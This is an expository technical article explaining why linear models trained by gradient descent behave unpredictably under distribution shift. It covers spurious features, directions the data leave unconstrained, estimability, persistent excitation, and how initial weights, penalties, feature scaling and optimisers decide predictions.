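# Spurious features and unconstrained directions: why linear models fail under distribution shift

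## Linear models, distribution shift and spurious features

A linear model predicts a quantity by multiplying each measured property of an input by a number and adding up the results. Statisticians have fitted such models since the early nineteenth century, and they survive inside much larger systems: the last layer of a typical neural network is a linear model that works on whatever the earlier layers compute. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) introduces them with house prices. Floor area and age are the *features*, the price is the *label*, and the model reads

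price = w_area · area + w_age · age + b.

The multipliers are the *weights*. The last term, the bias, is the prediction when every feature is zero. It can be treated as the weight of an extra feature that always equals 1, so it needs no separate symbol. With d features, an input is a vector x of d numbers. The weights form a vector w, and the prediction is the dot product w·x = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d. For a yes-or-no question, one codes the two classes as +1 and −1 and predicts the class that matches the sign of w·x.

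Training means choosing w so that the predictions fit a dataset with known labels. A *loss* measures the misfit. For numerical labels y, the usual choice is the squared loss, ½(w·x − y)². For two classes labelled y = ±1, it is the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−y w·x)). This is 0.69 when the score w·x is zero. When the score has size 3, the loss is about 0.05 if the sign is right and 3.05 if it is wrong. The logistic loss never reaches zero, so increasing the size of the score on a correctly classified example still lowers the loss a little.

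Gradient descent is the standard way to reduce the loss. It starts from initial weights w_init, which may be random or come from earlier training on other data (pre-training). It then computes the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, takes a small step the opposite way, and repeats. For squared loss, the gradient from one example is (w·x − y)x, the error times the input. The logistic gradient is also a multiple of x. Each example can therefore move the weights only along its own input vector.

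Models are rarely used on the same kind of data they were trained on. A tumour detector trained on tissue slides from one hospital may do poorly on slides from another. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) calls the training data the *reference dataset*, the distribution they come from the *reference distribution*, and the distribution the model is later used on the *shifted distribution*. Other authors call roughly the same two distributions "source" and "target", or "training" and "test environment".

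### Directions in the data

Suppose a reference dataset describes houses by two features, floor area and number of rooms, each expressed as a deviation from the average in convenient units. If the two deviations are always equal, every house is a point such as (1, 1), (2, 2) or (−1, −1), and the houses lie on a diagonal line through the origin. That line is the *span* of the inputs, the set of all their weighted sums, and it is the *reference subspace* of this dataset. The perpendicular line through the origin and (1, −1) is the *orthogonal complement*, the set of all vectors whose dot product with every training input is zero.

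A new house at (3, 1) is large but has few rooms. The nearest point on the diagonal is (2, 2), and the remainder is (1, −1). Finding the nearest point in a subspace is called *projection*. If P is the projection onto the reference subspace and P⊥ is the projection onto its orthogonal complement, then x = Px + P⊥x for any input x. In the example, P replaces both coordinates with their average. In general, if the training inputs are linearly independent and form the rows of a matrix X, then P = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹X.

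With d features and n examples, the reference subspace has at most n dimensions. If n is smaller than d, some direction is orthogonal to every training input. Such a direction is *unconstrained*, meaning the weights can move along it without changing the training loss.

Real data seldom line up this exactly, and the *covariance matrix* Σ describes the cases in between. Its diagonal entries are the variances of the features, and its off-diagonal entries measure how much each pair of features varies together. *Dive into Deep Learning* shows that the variance of the weighted sum v·x is vᵀΣv, so Σ gives the spread of the data in every direction. Suppose the two house features each have variance 1 and their correlation is α. The variance is then 1 + α along the diagonal of the feature plane and 1 − α across it. At α = 1, the variance across the diagonal is zero, as in the exact case above. At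 α = 0.99, it is 0.01, and the direction is *weakly varied*, meaning that the data vary along it only slightly.

A feature that always equals 1 has zero variance but is not orthogonal to the inputs, because covariance subtracts the mean and the span does not. If the model also has a bias, raising that feature's weight and lowering the bias by the same amount changes no training prediction. There is still an unconstrained direction, but it combines the feature's weight with the bias. Some papers avoid the issue by assuming the inputs have mean zero. Others use the matrix E[xxᵀ], which keeps the mean, and call it the covariance.

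### What makes a feature spurious

Most photographs of cows show grass and most photographs of camels show sand, so a classifier can label them well from the background alone. The accuracy of such a classifier collapses on photographs of cows in deserts and camels in meadows. The animal's shape is a *core feature*, meaning that its relation to the label holds under the shifts of interest. The background is a *spurious feature*, meaning that it helps in training but its relation to the label can change. Most authors would accept these descriptions, but their formal definitions differ, so a theorem proved under one paper's definition may not hold under another's.

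*Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) defines spurious features relative to a set of distributions that the model might face. The invariant, or core, features are those used by the classifier whose worst error over the set is smallest, and all other features are spurious. If the set leaves out distributions with cows in deserts, for example, this classifier could use grass to identify cows, and grass would then count as invariant.

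For Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, the test is redundancy. Their label is a weighted sum of core features z, namely y = θ*·z, and their spurious feature is another weighted sum of the same features, s = β*·z. Anyone who already has z learns nothing about the label from s. Nothing in this definition requires the link between s and the label to break. If β* happened to equal θ*, then s would equal the label under every distribution of z, and it would still count as spurious. (Khani and Liang do measure separately how badly a model errs when s changes while z stays put.)

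Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, use the example of a boat against a blue background. The label depends only on the boat. The background correlates with the boat but is independent of the label given the boat. Khani and Liang's s also meets this condition, because z determines it completely. In the typical case, however, the background is not a function of the boat. Bombari and Mondelli also give an example in which a digit is the core feature and its colour is the spurious one, each coded ±1 with correlation α. Given the digit, the colour has variance 1 − α², which is 0.19 at α = 0.9 and zero at α = 1. Khani and Liang study the zero-variance case. Bombari and Mondelli's theorems exclude it because they require an invertible covariance matrix, meaning some variance in every direction.

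Nagarajan and colleagues instead condition on the label. In the tasks they analyse, the spurious and core features are independent given the label, so among cows, the look of the individual animal carries no information about the field behind it. A feature computed from the core features will usually violate this assumption, and Nagarajan and colleagues say explicitly that it rules out the kind of failure Khani and Liang describe. The two papers therefore use the same name for different failures.

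Outside these formal settings, the term is used even more loosely. A survey, *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), defines a spurious attribute as one that is non-predictive of the label, and a spurious correlation as the association between the two. These definitions are consistent only if "non-predictive" refers to some distribution other than the training data, and the survey's definition does not specify one. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, read 287 papers and sorted them by their apparent objection to the correlation. In 44% the objection was that it fails to generalise, in 36% that it is irrelevant to the task, in 28% that it is harmful, and in 18% that it is unlike what a human would use. Many papers fell into more than one group. Only 12 papers (4%) used the causal sense.

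Yet the causal sense is the standard one in statistics, where a spurious correlation is one without a causal link. Bell and Wang give an example in which the two senses differ. Tidal range correlates with brightness at night because the moon's phase drives both. A statistician would call this correlation spurious, but brightness is still a good feature for predicting tides, and it will stay good under any shift that doesn't affect the moon. Bell and Wang also observe that researchers who demand correlations that generalise rarely say to which distributions. Their complaint is fair, because "spurious" has no definite meaning unless those distributions are specified.

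### Shifts inside and outside the support

A distribution shift can combine familiar things in a new way, as with the cow in the desert, or introduce something new. Cohen-Wang and colleagues illustrate the two cases with photographs of cats and dogs. In the first, 90% of the cats in the reference distribution are indoors and 90% of the dogs are outdoors, and the shift reverses the proportions. This is an *in-support shift* because every photograph in the shifted distribution could plausibly have come from the reference distribution. A classifier that used only the setting would drop from 90% accuracy to 10%. In the second case, the reference photographs were all taken during the day and the new ones at night. This shift is *out-of-support* because no night photograph could plausibly have come from the reference distribution.

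The earlier paper *OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) makes nearly the same distinction and quantifies it. It looks at features that do not cause the label and compares their probabilities in training (p) and test (q). *Diversity shift* is half the total absolute difference between p and q over feature values that occur in only one of the two. *Correlation shift* is half the total absolute change in label probabilities over values that occur in both, with each value weighted by √(pq). With equal numbers of cats and dogs, the indoor-outdoor reversal has diversity shift 0 and correlation shift 0.8. The move from day to night has diversity shift 1 and correlation shift 0.

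Natural shifts contain both in-support and out-of-support examples. Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to tell ordinary ImageNet photographs from sketches of the same objects, then used it to divide the sketches into 162 in-support examples and 50,727 out-of-support ones. The word "plausibly" in the definition leaves room for judgement, and in practice a classifier like this one determines which examples count as in-support.

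The support of the reference distribution also differs from the span of the dataset. A house at (100, 100) lies on the diagonal, so a linear model's prediction for it depends only on what the model learned along the diagonal, even though the reference distribution could not have produced such a house. An input can also be in the support but outside the span. When there are fewer examples than features, a new draw from the reference distribution will often have a component outside the span of the dataset, in a direction that the data leaves unconstrained.

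An older term, *covariate shift*, means that the distribution of inputs changes while the probability of each label given the input, p(y|x), stays the same. A change in p(y|x) is called *concept shift*. Neither definition mentions support, and papers differ on how covariate shift relates to it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call covariate shift typically in-support. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) describes diversity shift as a generalisation of covariate shift, which places covariate shift on the out-of-support side. The cats and dogs example suggests that it can be either. A photograph of a dog on a sofa still shows a dog after the indoor-outdoor reversal, so when the inputs are whole photographs, the reversal is an in-support covariate shift. The move from day to night is an out-of-support covariate shift. But if the model's only feature is whether the photograph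 was taken indoors or outdoors, the reversal becomes a concept shift, because the probability of a cat given "indoors" drops from 0.9 to 0.1.

Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, point out that a distribution determines p(y|x) only where it puts probability, so whether p(y|x) has changed is not well defined for inputs outside the old distribution's support. If that distribution covers only daytime photographs, for example, it is consistent with any probability that a given night photograph shows a dog. It is reasonable to believe that dogs are still dogs at night, but that belief can't be derived from the daytime photographs. The usual measure of concept shift compares the old and new labelling rules on the new inputs, so outside the old support its value is arbitrary, and no amount of reference data can estimate it.

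Raginsky and Recht (2026), in *Separating Geometry from Probability in the Analysis of Generalization*, distrust the whole vocabulary. Talk of "out-of-distribution" data assumes a fixed distribution that nobody can verify even in principle. They ask instead what one can predict, given a dataset and the model trained on it, about that model's error on an arbitrary new dataset. The houses show how little the answer may owe to the data. Any prediction splits into two parts,

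w·x = (Pw)·(Px) + (P⊥w)·(P⊥x),

and for every training house the second part is zero. The weights (1, 1), (2, 0) and (5, −3) all value a house at (t, t) at 2t, so they fit the reference dataset equally well. For the house at (3, 1) they give 4, 6 and 12. Cohen-Wang and colleagues prove that under gradient descent on the logistic loss the initial weights settle the matter, and other training procedures settle it in other ways. In each case something besides the data picks the number. What decides a model's behaviour where its data carry no information?

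## What training leaves undetermined

Gradient descent changes the weights only along the training inputs, so whatever the initial weights contain in other directions is still there when training ends. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give this observation an exact form in their Theorem 4.1. They take the logistic loss summed over a reference dataset and impose two conditions. The training inputs must lie in a subspace with fewer than d dimensions, and the loss must have a minimum, meaning that some finite weights attain its lowest value. Gradient descent with a suitable step size then converges to

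ŵ = w_ref + P⊥w_init.

The vector w_ref lies in the reference subspace and depends only on the reference dataset. The second term, P⊥w_init, is the part of the initial weights orthogonal to every training input. It adds nothing to the score of an input x inside the reference subspace, so two models trained from different initial weights give x the same score. For any other input, their scores differ by the dot product of P⊥x with the difference between the two sets of initial weights.

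### Why the orthogonal part survives

The proof starts from the gradient of the loss,

∇L(w) = −Σ [y / (1 + e^(y w·x))] x,

where the sum runs over the training examples. The bracket is a single number for each example, so the gradient is a weighted sum of training inputs and lies in the reference subspace. Each update subtracts a multiple of the gradient and therefore leaves P⊥w as it was. This much holds for any differentiable loss that depends on the weights only through w·x, for any step size, and for updates computed on a few examples at a time. It fails if one adds a penalty on the weights, or uses an optimiser such as Adam that rescales each coordinate of the gradient separately.

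What remains is to show that training always ends at the same point inside the subspace. Suppose some weights w* minimise the loss. Their projection Pw* gives every training input the same score as w* does, so it has the same loss and is also a minimiser. The reference subspace therefore contains at least one minimiser. To see that it contains only one, consider the curvature of the loss in a direction a, which is

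Σ (a·x)² / (2 + e^(w·x) + e^(−w·x)).

This is zero only if a·x = 0 for every training input. No nonzero a in the reference subspace can satisfy that condition, because a is a weighted sum of training inputs and would have to be orthogonal to itself. The loss is therefore strictly convex within the subspace, so w_ref is its only minimiser there.

With a step size of 4/‖X‖², a run that starts in the reference subspace converges to w_ref. Here ‖X‖ is the largest factor by which the input matrix can stretch a vector, and the curvature never exceeds ‖X‖²/4. A standard result in convex optimisation then guarantees that the gap between the loss and its minimum shrinks at least as fast as 1/t after t steps, and that no step takes the weights farther from w_ref. The run therefore stays inside a ball around w_ref. On this ball the curvature has a positive lower bound, so a small gap in the loss implies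 a small distance from w_ref. Cohen-Wang and colleagues state the lower bound for every closed convex subset of the reference subspace. That is too broad, since the whole subspace is such a subset and the curvature approaches zero as the scores grow, but their proof needs only the ball.

The last step is an induction that compares two runs of gradient descent, one from w_init and one from its projection Pw_init. Their weights initially differ by P⊥w_init. If they differ by this vector after t steps, both runs have the same score on each training input and therefore the same gradient. They then take the same step, so the difference is still P⊥w_init after t + 1 steps. The run from Pw_init converges to w_ref, so the run from w_init converges to w_ref + P⊥w_init, which proves the theorem.

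For squared loss the result is simpler, because a minimum always exists. Write y for the vector of training labels. The gradient is Xᵀ(Xw − y), and gradient descent converges to

ŵ = X⁺y + (I − X⁺X)w_init.

Here I is the identity matrix and X⁺ is the *pseudoinverse* of X, which maps the labels to the shortest weight vector among those that fit them as well as possible. The product X⁺X is the projection P, so the formula has the same two parts as before. Along an eigenvector of XᵀX with eigenvalue λ, each step of size η multiplies the remaining error by 1 − ηλ. If λ is positive and η is small enough, the error shrinks to zero, though slowly when λ is small. If λ is zero, the factor is 1 and the weights never change in that direction. Gradient descent started from zero therefore converges to X⁺y, which is the minimum-norm solution whenever an exact fit exists. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues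 (2017) start from this known result in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*.

In the earlier house example, the data-determined part is (1, 1). Training from (0, 0), (1, −1) and (4, −4) ends at (1, 1), (2, 0) and (5, −3), respectively. These are the three sets of weights that gave different predictions for the house at (3, 1).

### Zero, constant and duplicated features

Cohen-Wang and colleagues informally describe their first condition as a lack of variation in certain features, but variation can be missing in several ways, with different consequences.

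The simplest case is a feature that is zero in every training example. Suppose a spam filter has one feature for each word, and no training message contains the word "invoice". The direction of that feature is orthogonal to every training input, so training never changes its weight. If the weight started at 0, the word has no effect when it appears in a new message. If it started at a random value of 0.3, each occurrence adds 0.3 to the score, whether or not the word indicates spam.

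A feature that always equals 1 behaves differently. Suppose every house in a dataset has mains electricity, coded as 1, and the price is 3 · area + 5. If the model has no separate bias, the only weights that fit houses of different sizes are 3 for area and 5 for electricity. Training gives the electricity feature a large weight, even though it never varies, because it serves as the intercept. For a house without electricity, the feature is 0 and the prediction drops by 5. The real difference in price might be 1 or 20, and the data contain no information about it. The inputs (1, 1) and (2, 1) span the whole plane, so the initial weights make no difference here, and the shift to houses without electricity stays inside the reference subspace even though it is out-of-support.

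If the model has a bias, gradient descent from zero splits the intercept of 5 equally between the bias and the electricity weight, so the prediction for the house without electricity drops by 2.5. If the labels require no intercept, as when area and price are both measured from their averages, the constant feature gets a weight of zero, and changing it later doesn't affect the predictions.

The case closest to spurious correlation has two features that always move together. Let c be a core feature that takes the values ±1, let the label be y = c, and let s be a spurious feature that equals c throughout training. The inputs are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and any two weights that add up to 1 fit them perfectly. If both weights start at zero, they rise together and stop at (½, ½), because every gradient is a multiple of (1, 1). If s then flips, the model's prediction for the new input (1, −1) is ½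 − ½ = 0, halfway between the two labels. A model that starts from (1, 0) stays there and correctly predicts 1, while one that starts from (0, 1) also stays there but predicts −1.

Noisy labels lead to the same outcome under the logistic loss. If the label matches c and s in 90% of the training examples, the loss is lowest when the two weights add up to log 9, or about 2.2. Starting from (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), gradient descent reaches about (1.1, 1.1), (1.6, 0.6) and (0.6, 1.6). The three models give the same score to every training example, but their scores on the input (1, −1) are 0, 1 and −1.

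Both c and s vary as much as a feature with values ±1 can, but their difference s − c is zero in every training example. If one rewrites the inputs as the average and difference of the two features, the difference is a feature that is always zero, like the word "invoice". A perfect spurious correlation is therefore a missing direction, and checking the variance of each feature separately will not reveal it. The same applies to the redundant features that Khani and Liang study, where s = β*·z for core features z. The vector (β*, −1) is orthogonal to every input (z, s), so the data do not constrain the weights along it.

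Adding a single counterexample, the input (1, −1) with label 1, to the noiseless dataset closes this gap, because (1, 0) is then the only choice of weights that fits. In the example of cats and dogs indoors and outdoors, 10% of each class appears in its less common setting, so if the features are the animal's shape and the setting, the inputs span the whole feature space. If the loss also has a minimum, the initial weights don't affect where gradient descent ends up. Theorem 4.1 does not explain why a linear classifier might rely on the setting in such a dataset.

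### When the weights grow without limit

The logistic theorem requires the loss to have a minimum, which excludes a large class of problems. A dataset is *linearly separable* if some weights give every training example a score with the correct sign. Doubling those weights doubles every score and lowers the loss, so no finite weights minimize it. Any dataset with linearly independent inputs is separable, whatever its labels, because a single w can satisfy w·x = y for every example. Datasets with fewer examples than features, the most familiar source of unconstrained directions, are usually separable for this reason. The theorem therefore applies mainly to larger datasets with noisy labels, in which some combination of features happens not to vary.

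For separable data, Soudry and colleagues prove that the weights after t steps take the form

w(t) = v log t + r(t).

The vector v is the *max-margin* vector, the shortest one for which y v·x is at least 1 on every training example. The remainder r(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets, and in the exceptions it grows no faster than log log t. The direction and speed of the weights' growth both follow from the gradient formula. Once all the scores are large, an example's contribution to the gradient is roughly e^(−y w·x), so the examples with the smallest margins dominate and the weights grow along a weighted sum of them. As the scores rise, the gradient shrinks exponentially, so the weights grow only logarithmically.

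This growth stays inside the reference subspace. The orthogonal part of the weights is P⊥w_init at every step, just as in the case with a minimum. Soudry and colleagues use the same kind of invariance in their appendix to show which limit r(t) approaches. The orthogonal part's share of the weights shrinks as the rest grows, so the direction of w(t) converges to that of v regardless of the initial weights. But the convergence is very slow. The natural logarithm of a thousand is 6.9 and that of a million is 13.8, so halving the share can take a thousand times as many steps. The training loss falls like 1/t and will look negligible long before the initial weights do.

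How much the shrinking share helps depends on the new input. In the noiseless example, where c = s = y, gradient descent on the average logistic loss with step size 1 never changes the score for the flipped input (1, −1). That score stays equal to the difference between the two initial weights.

If s only flips to half strength, the input is (1, −½), which has a component inside the reference subspace, so the growing part of the weights eventually dominates. The model classifies this input correctly after 9 steps from initial weights (0, 1), but needs about 81,000 steps from (0, 4). Quadrupling the initial weights quadruples the score the model must reach along the diagonal. Because that score grows logarithmically with training time, the number of steps needed grows exponentially with the size of the initial weights.

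Larger steps do not change the destination. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2023) contains a proof that the weights approach the same max-margin direction, at the same rate of 1/log t, even when the step size is constant and large. (Under the exponential loss, e^(−y w·x), steps of that kind can make gradient descent diverge.)

Soudry and colleagues point out that if the data are separable and the intercept is the weight b of an extra feature equal to 1, gradient descent favours the separator that minimises ‖w‖² + b². The standard support vector machine minimises only ‖w‖², so the two methods can choose different boundaries for the same data.

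### Estimable functions

Statisticians have long asked which quantities a dataset can determine. Suppose the expected labels are Xβ, where the rows of X are the training inputs and β is the vector of unknown true weights. *The Four Types of Estimable Functions*, part of the manual for SAS's statistics package, gives the classical definition. A weighted sum of the true weights, L·β, is *estimable* if and only if some weighted sum of the observed labels has L·β as its expected value. A weighted sum k·y of the labels has expected value (Xᵀk)·β, so L must be a weighted sum of the training inputs. A prediction x·β for a new input x is therefore estimable exactly when x lies in the reference subspace.

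Lenth (2015), in *Estimability Tools for Package Developers*, shows what can happen when software ignores the distinction. His dataset has nine observations and four predictors, two of which are redundant: x3 = 3x1 − 2x2 and x4 = x2 − x1 + 4. The standard fitting function in the programming language R deals with redundancy by going through the predictors in order and dropping any that depend on the earlier ones. When Lenth enters them from x1 to x4, the fitted model is 5 + 3x1. When he enters them in reverse, it is −19 + 3x3 + 6x4. The two formulas agree on all nine observations, but they give these predictions for six new inputs:

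| x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 | Order x1 to x4 | Order x4 to x1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 7 | 2 | 14 | 14 |
| 6 | 2 | 14 | 4 | 23 | 47 |
| 6 | 2 | 14 | 0 | 23 | 23 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | −19 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 14 |

The predictions agree only for the three inputs that satisfy the formulas for both x3 and x4. For other inputs, the predictions depend on the order in which the predictors were listed, just as they depend on the initial weights in gradient descent.

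R prints a general warning that predictions from such a fit may be misleading. Lenth's *estimability* package tests each new input separately and returns a missing value if the prediction is not estimable. It rejects x if the length of P⊥x is at least one ten-thousandth of the length of x, with the intercept counted as a feature. The test needs only one fitted model, because it depends on the training inputs and not on the weights. The package is still in use, and Lenth and Dumelle (2026) released version 2.0.0 in June 2026.

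Lenth also warns against using missing coefficients to infer which predictions are unsafe, as some R users had tried to do. In his example, every predictor lacks a coefficient in one of the two fits, so the missing coefficients cannot be used to identify the unsafe predictions. Removing x4 makes five of the six predictions estimable, but only by assuming that its weight is zero. An estimable prediction can still be badly wrong. For example, the prediction for the house at (100, 100) is estimable, although the house is far larger than any in the data.

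### Persistent excitation

Engineers face this problem when they estimate a machine's parameters while it is running. A good controller keeps the machine close to a set point, and the resulting data may contain too little information to identify how the machine works, according to lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare. *Persistent excitation* is the condition that rules this out. It dates back to *Numerical Identification of Linear Dynamic Systems from Normal Operating Records* (Åström and Bohlin, 1966).

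The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) illustrates the difficulty with a constant input, which cannot distinguish two models that have the same steady-state gain (the ratio of settled output to input). Suppose a machine's output y_t responds to an input u_t according to y_(t+1) = a·y_t + b·u_t. With a constant input of 1, the output settles at 2 if a = 0.5 and b = 1, and also if a = 0.9 and b = 0.2. The features (y_t, u_t) then stay at (2, 1). The two parameter vectors (a, b) differ by (0.4, −0.8), which is orthogonal to (2, 1), so both models make the same prediction for as long as the input stays at 1. If the operator raises the input to 3, the next output is 4 under the first set of parameters and 2.4 under the second.

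Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Partial Excitation in Parameter Learning*, give the formal definition. Let φ(t) be the vector of features at time t. It is persistently exciting if there are positive numbers T, k_a and k_b such that

k_a I ≤ ∫ φφᵀ ≤ k_b I

for every time window of length T. The inequalities compare the matrices in every direction, so the lower bound requires the features to have at least a certain amount of energy along each direction in every window. The integral corresponds to XᵀX for a fixed dataset. Like XᵀX, it keeps the mean, so a feature stuck at 1 counts as excited. The condition covers every window because the true parameters may drift, which makes old data less useful.

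Under *partial* persistent excitation, a projection matrix replaces the identity matrix I, and the bounds apply only within a subspace. Cao and colleagues give the example φ(t) = (sin t, −sin t), where the difference between the two features is well excited but their sum is always zero. This is the duplicated feature again with one sign reversed. *Composite Learning Adaptive Control under Non-Persistent Partial Excitation* (2024) describes the part of the estimation error orthogonal to all past features as "never excited". That part can begin to shrink only when features arrive in a new direction.

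Engineers can often address this problem because they choose the inputs. *A note on persistency of excitation* (Willems, Rapisarda and colleagues, 2005) proves that for a broad class of linear systems, a sufficiently exciting signal yields stretches of data that span everything the system can do. Cao and colleagues consider networks of sensors in which no single sensor receives enough variation. If each direction appears in at least one sensor's data, the sensors can recover every parameter by exchanging estimates with their neighbours, and without noise the errors shrink to zero exponentially.

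For a single estimator with a missing direction, Cao and colleagues minimise the squared errors, discounted by age, plus the term

(α/2) e^(−βt) ‖θ − θ₀‖²,

where θ₀ is a prior estimate of the parameters and α and β are positive. This term fades exponentially, and in the excited directions the influence of θ₀ fades with it. In an unexcited direction, the errors do not depend on θ at all, so the fading term is the only one left. However small it becomes, its minimum is still at θ₀, and the prior estimate stays in place for good.

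## How initial weights, penalties and feature scaling fill the gap

Suppose every training input has the form (c, 3c) and its label is c. The first feature is the core feature. The second is spurious: after training it flips its sign, so the new inputs are (c, −3c), while the labels are still c. Weights (w₁, w₂) fit the training data exactly whenever w₁ + 3w₂ = 1. After the shift, any such fit predicts

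(w₁ − 3w₂)c = (2w₁ − 1)c.

Since w₁ can be any number, a perfect fit can predict any multiple of c. Common ways of choosing a fit give these answers under squared loss:

| How the fit is chosen | Weights | Prediction for (c, −3c) |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest sum of absolute weights | (0, 1/3) | −c |
| Minimum-norm solution (gradient descent from zero) | (0.1, 0.3) | −0.8c |
| Smallest largest weight (sign-based descent from zero) | (1/4, 1/4) | −0.5c |
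| Minimum-norm solution after dividing the second feature by 3 | (1/2, 1/6) in the original units | 0 |
| Multiplicative updates from (1, 1) | (0.54, 0.15) | 0.07c |
| Gradient descent from (1, 0) | (1, 0) | c |

Only the last row is right, because its training started at the correct weights. Nothing in the training data favors those weights. If the first feature had flipped instead, the new inputs would be (−c, 3c), and (0, 1/3) would be correct.

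The first three rows use different measures of the size of the weights. One unit of weight on the second feature contributes three times as much to the prediction as one unit on the first. The sum of absolute weights is therefore smallest when all the weight is on the second feature, where it is 1/3, compared with 1 when all the weight is on the first. Squared length penalizes large weights disproportionately, so the minimum-norm solution spreads the weight across both features, but still in the ratio 1 to 3. If only the largest weight counts, raising the smaller one to match it does not increase the penalty, and the weights end up equal.

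Each rule is a guess about the true weights. In *Minimum Norm Interpolation via the Local Theory of Banach Spaces*, Kur and Bizeul (2026) make the guess explicit by assuming that fitting pure noise requires a larger norm than fitting the true signal. Whether this holds depends on the norm and the true signal. For example, if only a few features matter, the sum of absolute weights is usually a better choice than the Euclidean length.

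### The units of the features

If the second feature is a length in feet, dividing it by 3 converts it to yards. This adds no information, and a model can still make every prediction it could before by tripling the weight. But it changes which solution has the smallest norm. The inputs become (c, c), the minimum-norm solution becomes (½, ½), and the prediction after the flip changes from −0.8c to 0.

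More generally, if the second feature is k times the first, the minimum-norm solution predicts

c(1 − k²)/(1 + k²)

after the flip. This is −0.8c at k = 3 and 0.8c at k = 1/3, so a change of units alone can turn a badly wrong model into a nearly right one. With the smallest sum of absolute weights the change is abrupt. The prediction is −c for every k above 1 and c for every k between 0 and 1, and at k = 1 all non-negative weights that add up to 1 are tied.

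Real datasets show the same sensitivity. In *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression*, Larsson and Wallin (2025) fitted the lasso, which penalises the sum of absolute weights, to four standard datasets. They scaled the features in two common ways, dividing each by its standard deviation (after subtracting the mean) or by its largest absolute value. On the dataset *triazines*, the five features with the largest weights under the first scaling all had a weight of zero under the second. On a housing dataset, this happened to one of the top five. They found almost no earlier research on the question, and say people usually choose a scaling because it is standard or computationally convenient. Their results show that a preprocessing step can determine which features a model uses, though they don't isolate the effect of unconstrained directions, since the penalty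 also acts where the data vary.

### A ridge penalty erases the initial weights

A ridge penalty adds (λ/2)‖w‖² to the training loss. Its gradient, λw, does not depend on the data. In an unconstrained direction the data contribute no gradient, so only the penalty changes the weights. Each step of gradient descent with step size η then multiplies P⊥w by 1 − ηλ. With a small enough step size, the orthogonal part of the initial weights decays to zero for any positive λ, and all starting points lead to the same fit. As λ approaches zero, that fit approaches the minimum-norm solution.

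If the only training example is (1, 3) with label 1 and training starts at the correct weights (1, 0), the part of the weights orthogonal to the example is (0.9, −0.3). With λ = 0.01 and η = 0.1, the penalty shrinks this part by 0.1% per step, while the prediction for the training example stays between 0.999 and 1. The prediction for (1, −3) starts at the correct value of 1, falls below zero after about 810 steps and eventually settles at −0.8. The same penalty helps if training starts at (−1, 2/3). Those weights fit the training example equally well but predict −3 for (1, −3), and the penalty improves that prediction to −0.8.

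After T training steps, about e^(−ηλT) of the initial weight in an unconstrained direction remains, so a short run with a weak penalty can leave most of it in place. In this example, 90% remains after 100 steps.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) distinguishes regularisation, which gives up some fit to the data, from an inductive bias, which breaks ties between models that fit equally well. A ridge penalty does both, because it reduces the fit somewhat along directions in which the data vary and breaks the tie along directions in which they do not.

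### Random initial weights add variance

Without a penalty, the theorem of Cohen-Wang and colleagues leaves the term w_init·(P⊥x) in the score of a new input x. Suppose the initial weights are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance t². The term then has mean zero, and its variance is the sum of t² times each squared coordinate of P⊥x, which is

t²‖P⊥x‖².

For the flipped input (1, −3), P⊥x is (1.8, −0.6) and its squared length is 3.6. Gradient descent on the squared loss therefore predicts −0.8 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.9t. If the initial weights are normally distributed with t = 1, about a third of training runs get the sign right. At t = 0.1, practically none do. Smaller initial weights bring the runs' predictions closer together, but they cluster around the minimum-norm prediction of −0.8, which has the wrong sign. Averaging many runs also moves the result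 toward −0.8. Agreement between runs is therefore weak evidence that a prediction is correct.

The added variance can also be substantial for ordinary inputs. Suppose there are n training examples and d > n independent features, each with mean 0 and variance 1. For a new input from the same distribution, ‖P⊥x‖² is d − n on average. If the initial weights have variance 1/d, a common choice, they add an average variance of 1 − n/d to the prediction.

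Under the logistic loss, training can undo good initial weights even without a penalty. Let c be ±1 and let the labels again equal c, so that the data are separable. With initial weights (1, 0), the inputs (1, 3) and (1, −3) both score 1. Training raises the score of (1, 3), and each unit of increase lowers the score of (1, −3) by 0.8. The model misclassifies the flipped input, (1, −3), once the score of (1, 3) passes 2.25, which happens after only eight steps of gradient descent with step size 0.1.

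### How optimisers leave the reference subspace

*Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) describes plain gradient descent under squared loss as ending at the exact fit closest to the initial weights. An optimiser's tendency to reach some fits rather than others is called its *implicit bias* because the loss does not specify it.

Sign-based descent uses only the sign of each gradient coordinate. In the example, every gradient is a multiple of (1, 3), so its two coordinates have the same sign and each step changes both weights by the same amount. From zero, the weights move along the diagonal to (1/4, 1/4). That point is the sum of (0.1, 0.3), which lies in the reference subspace, and (0.15, −0.05), which is orthogonal to it. The orthogonal part comes from the optimiser, since the initial weights had none.

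Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026) prove in *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* that for a single training input, sign descent from zero reaches the fit whose largest weight is smallest. The step sizes must shrink to zero, but slowly enough that their sum is infinite. With a fixed step, the weights can only get close to this fit. In the example with c = 1, steps of 0.1 leave the weights alternating between (0.2, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.3).

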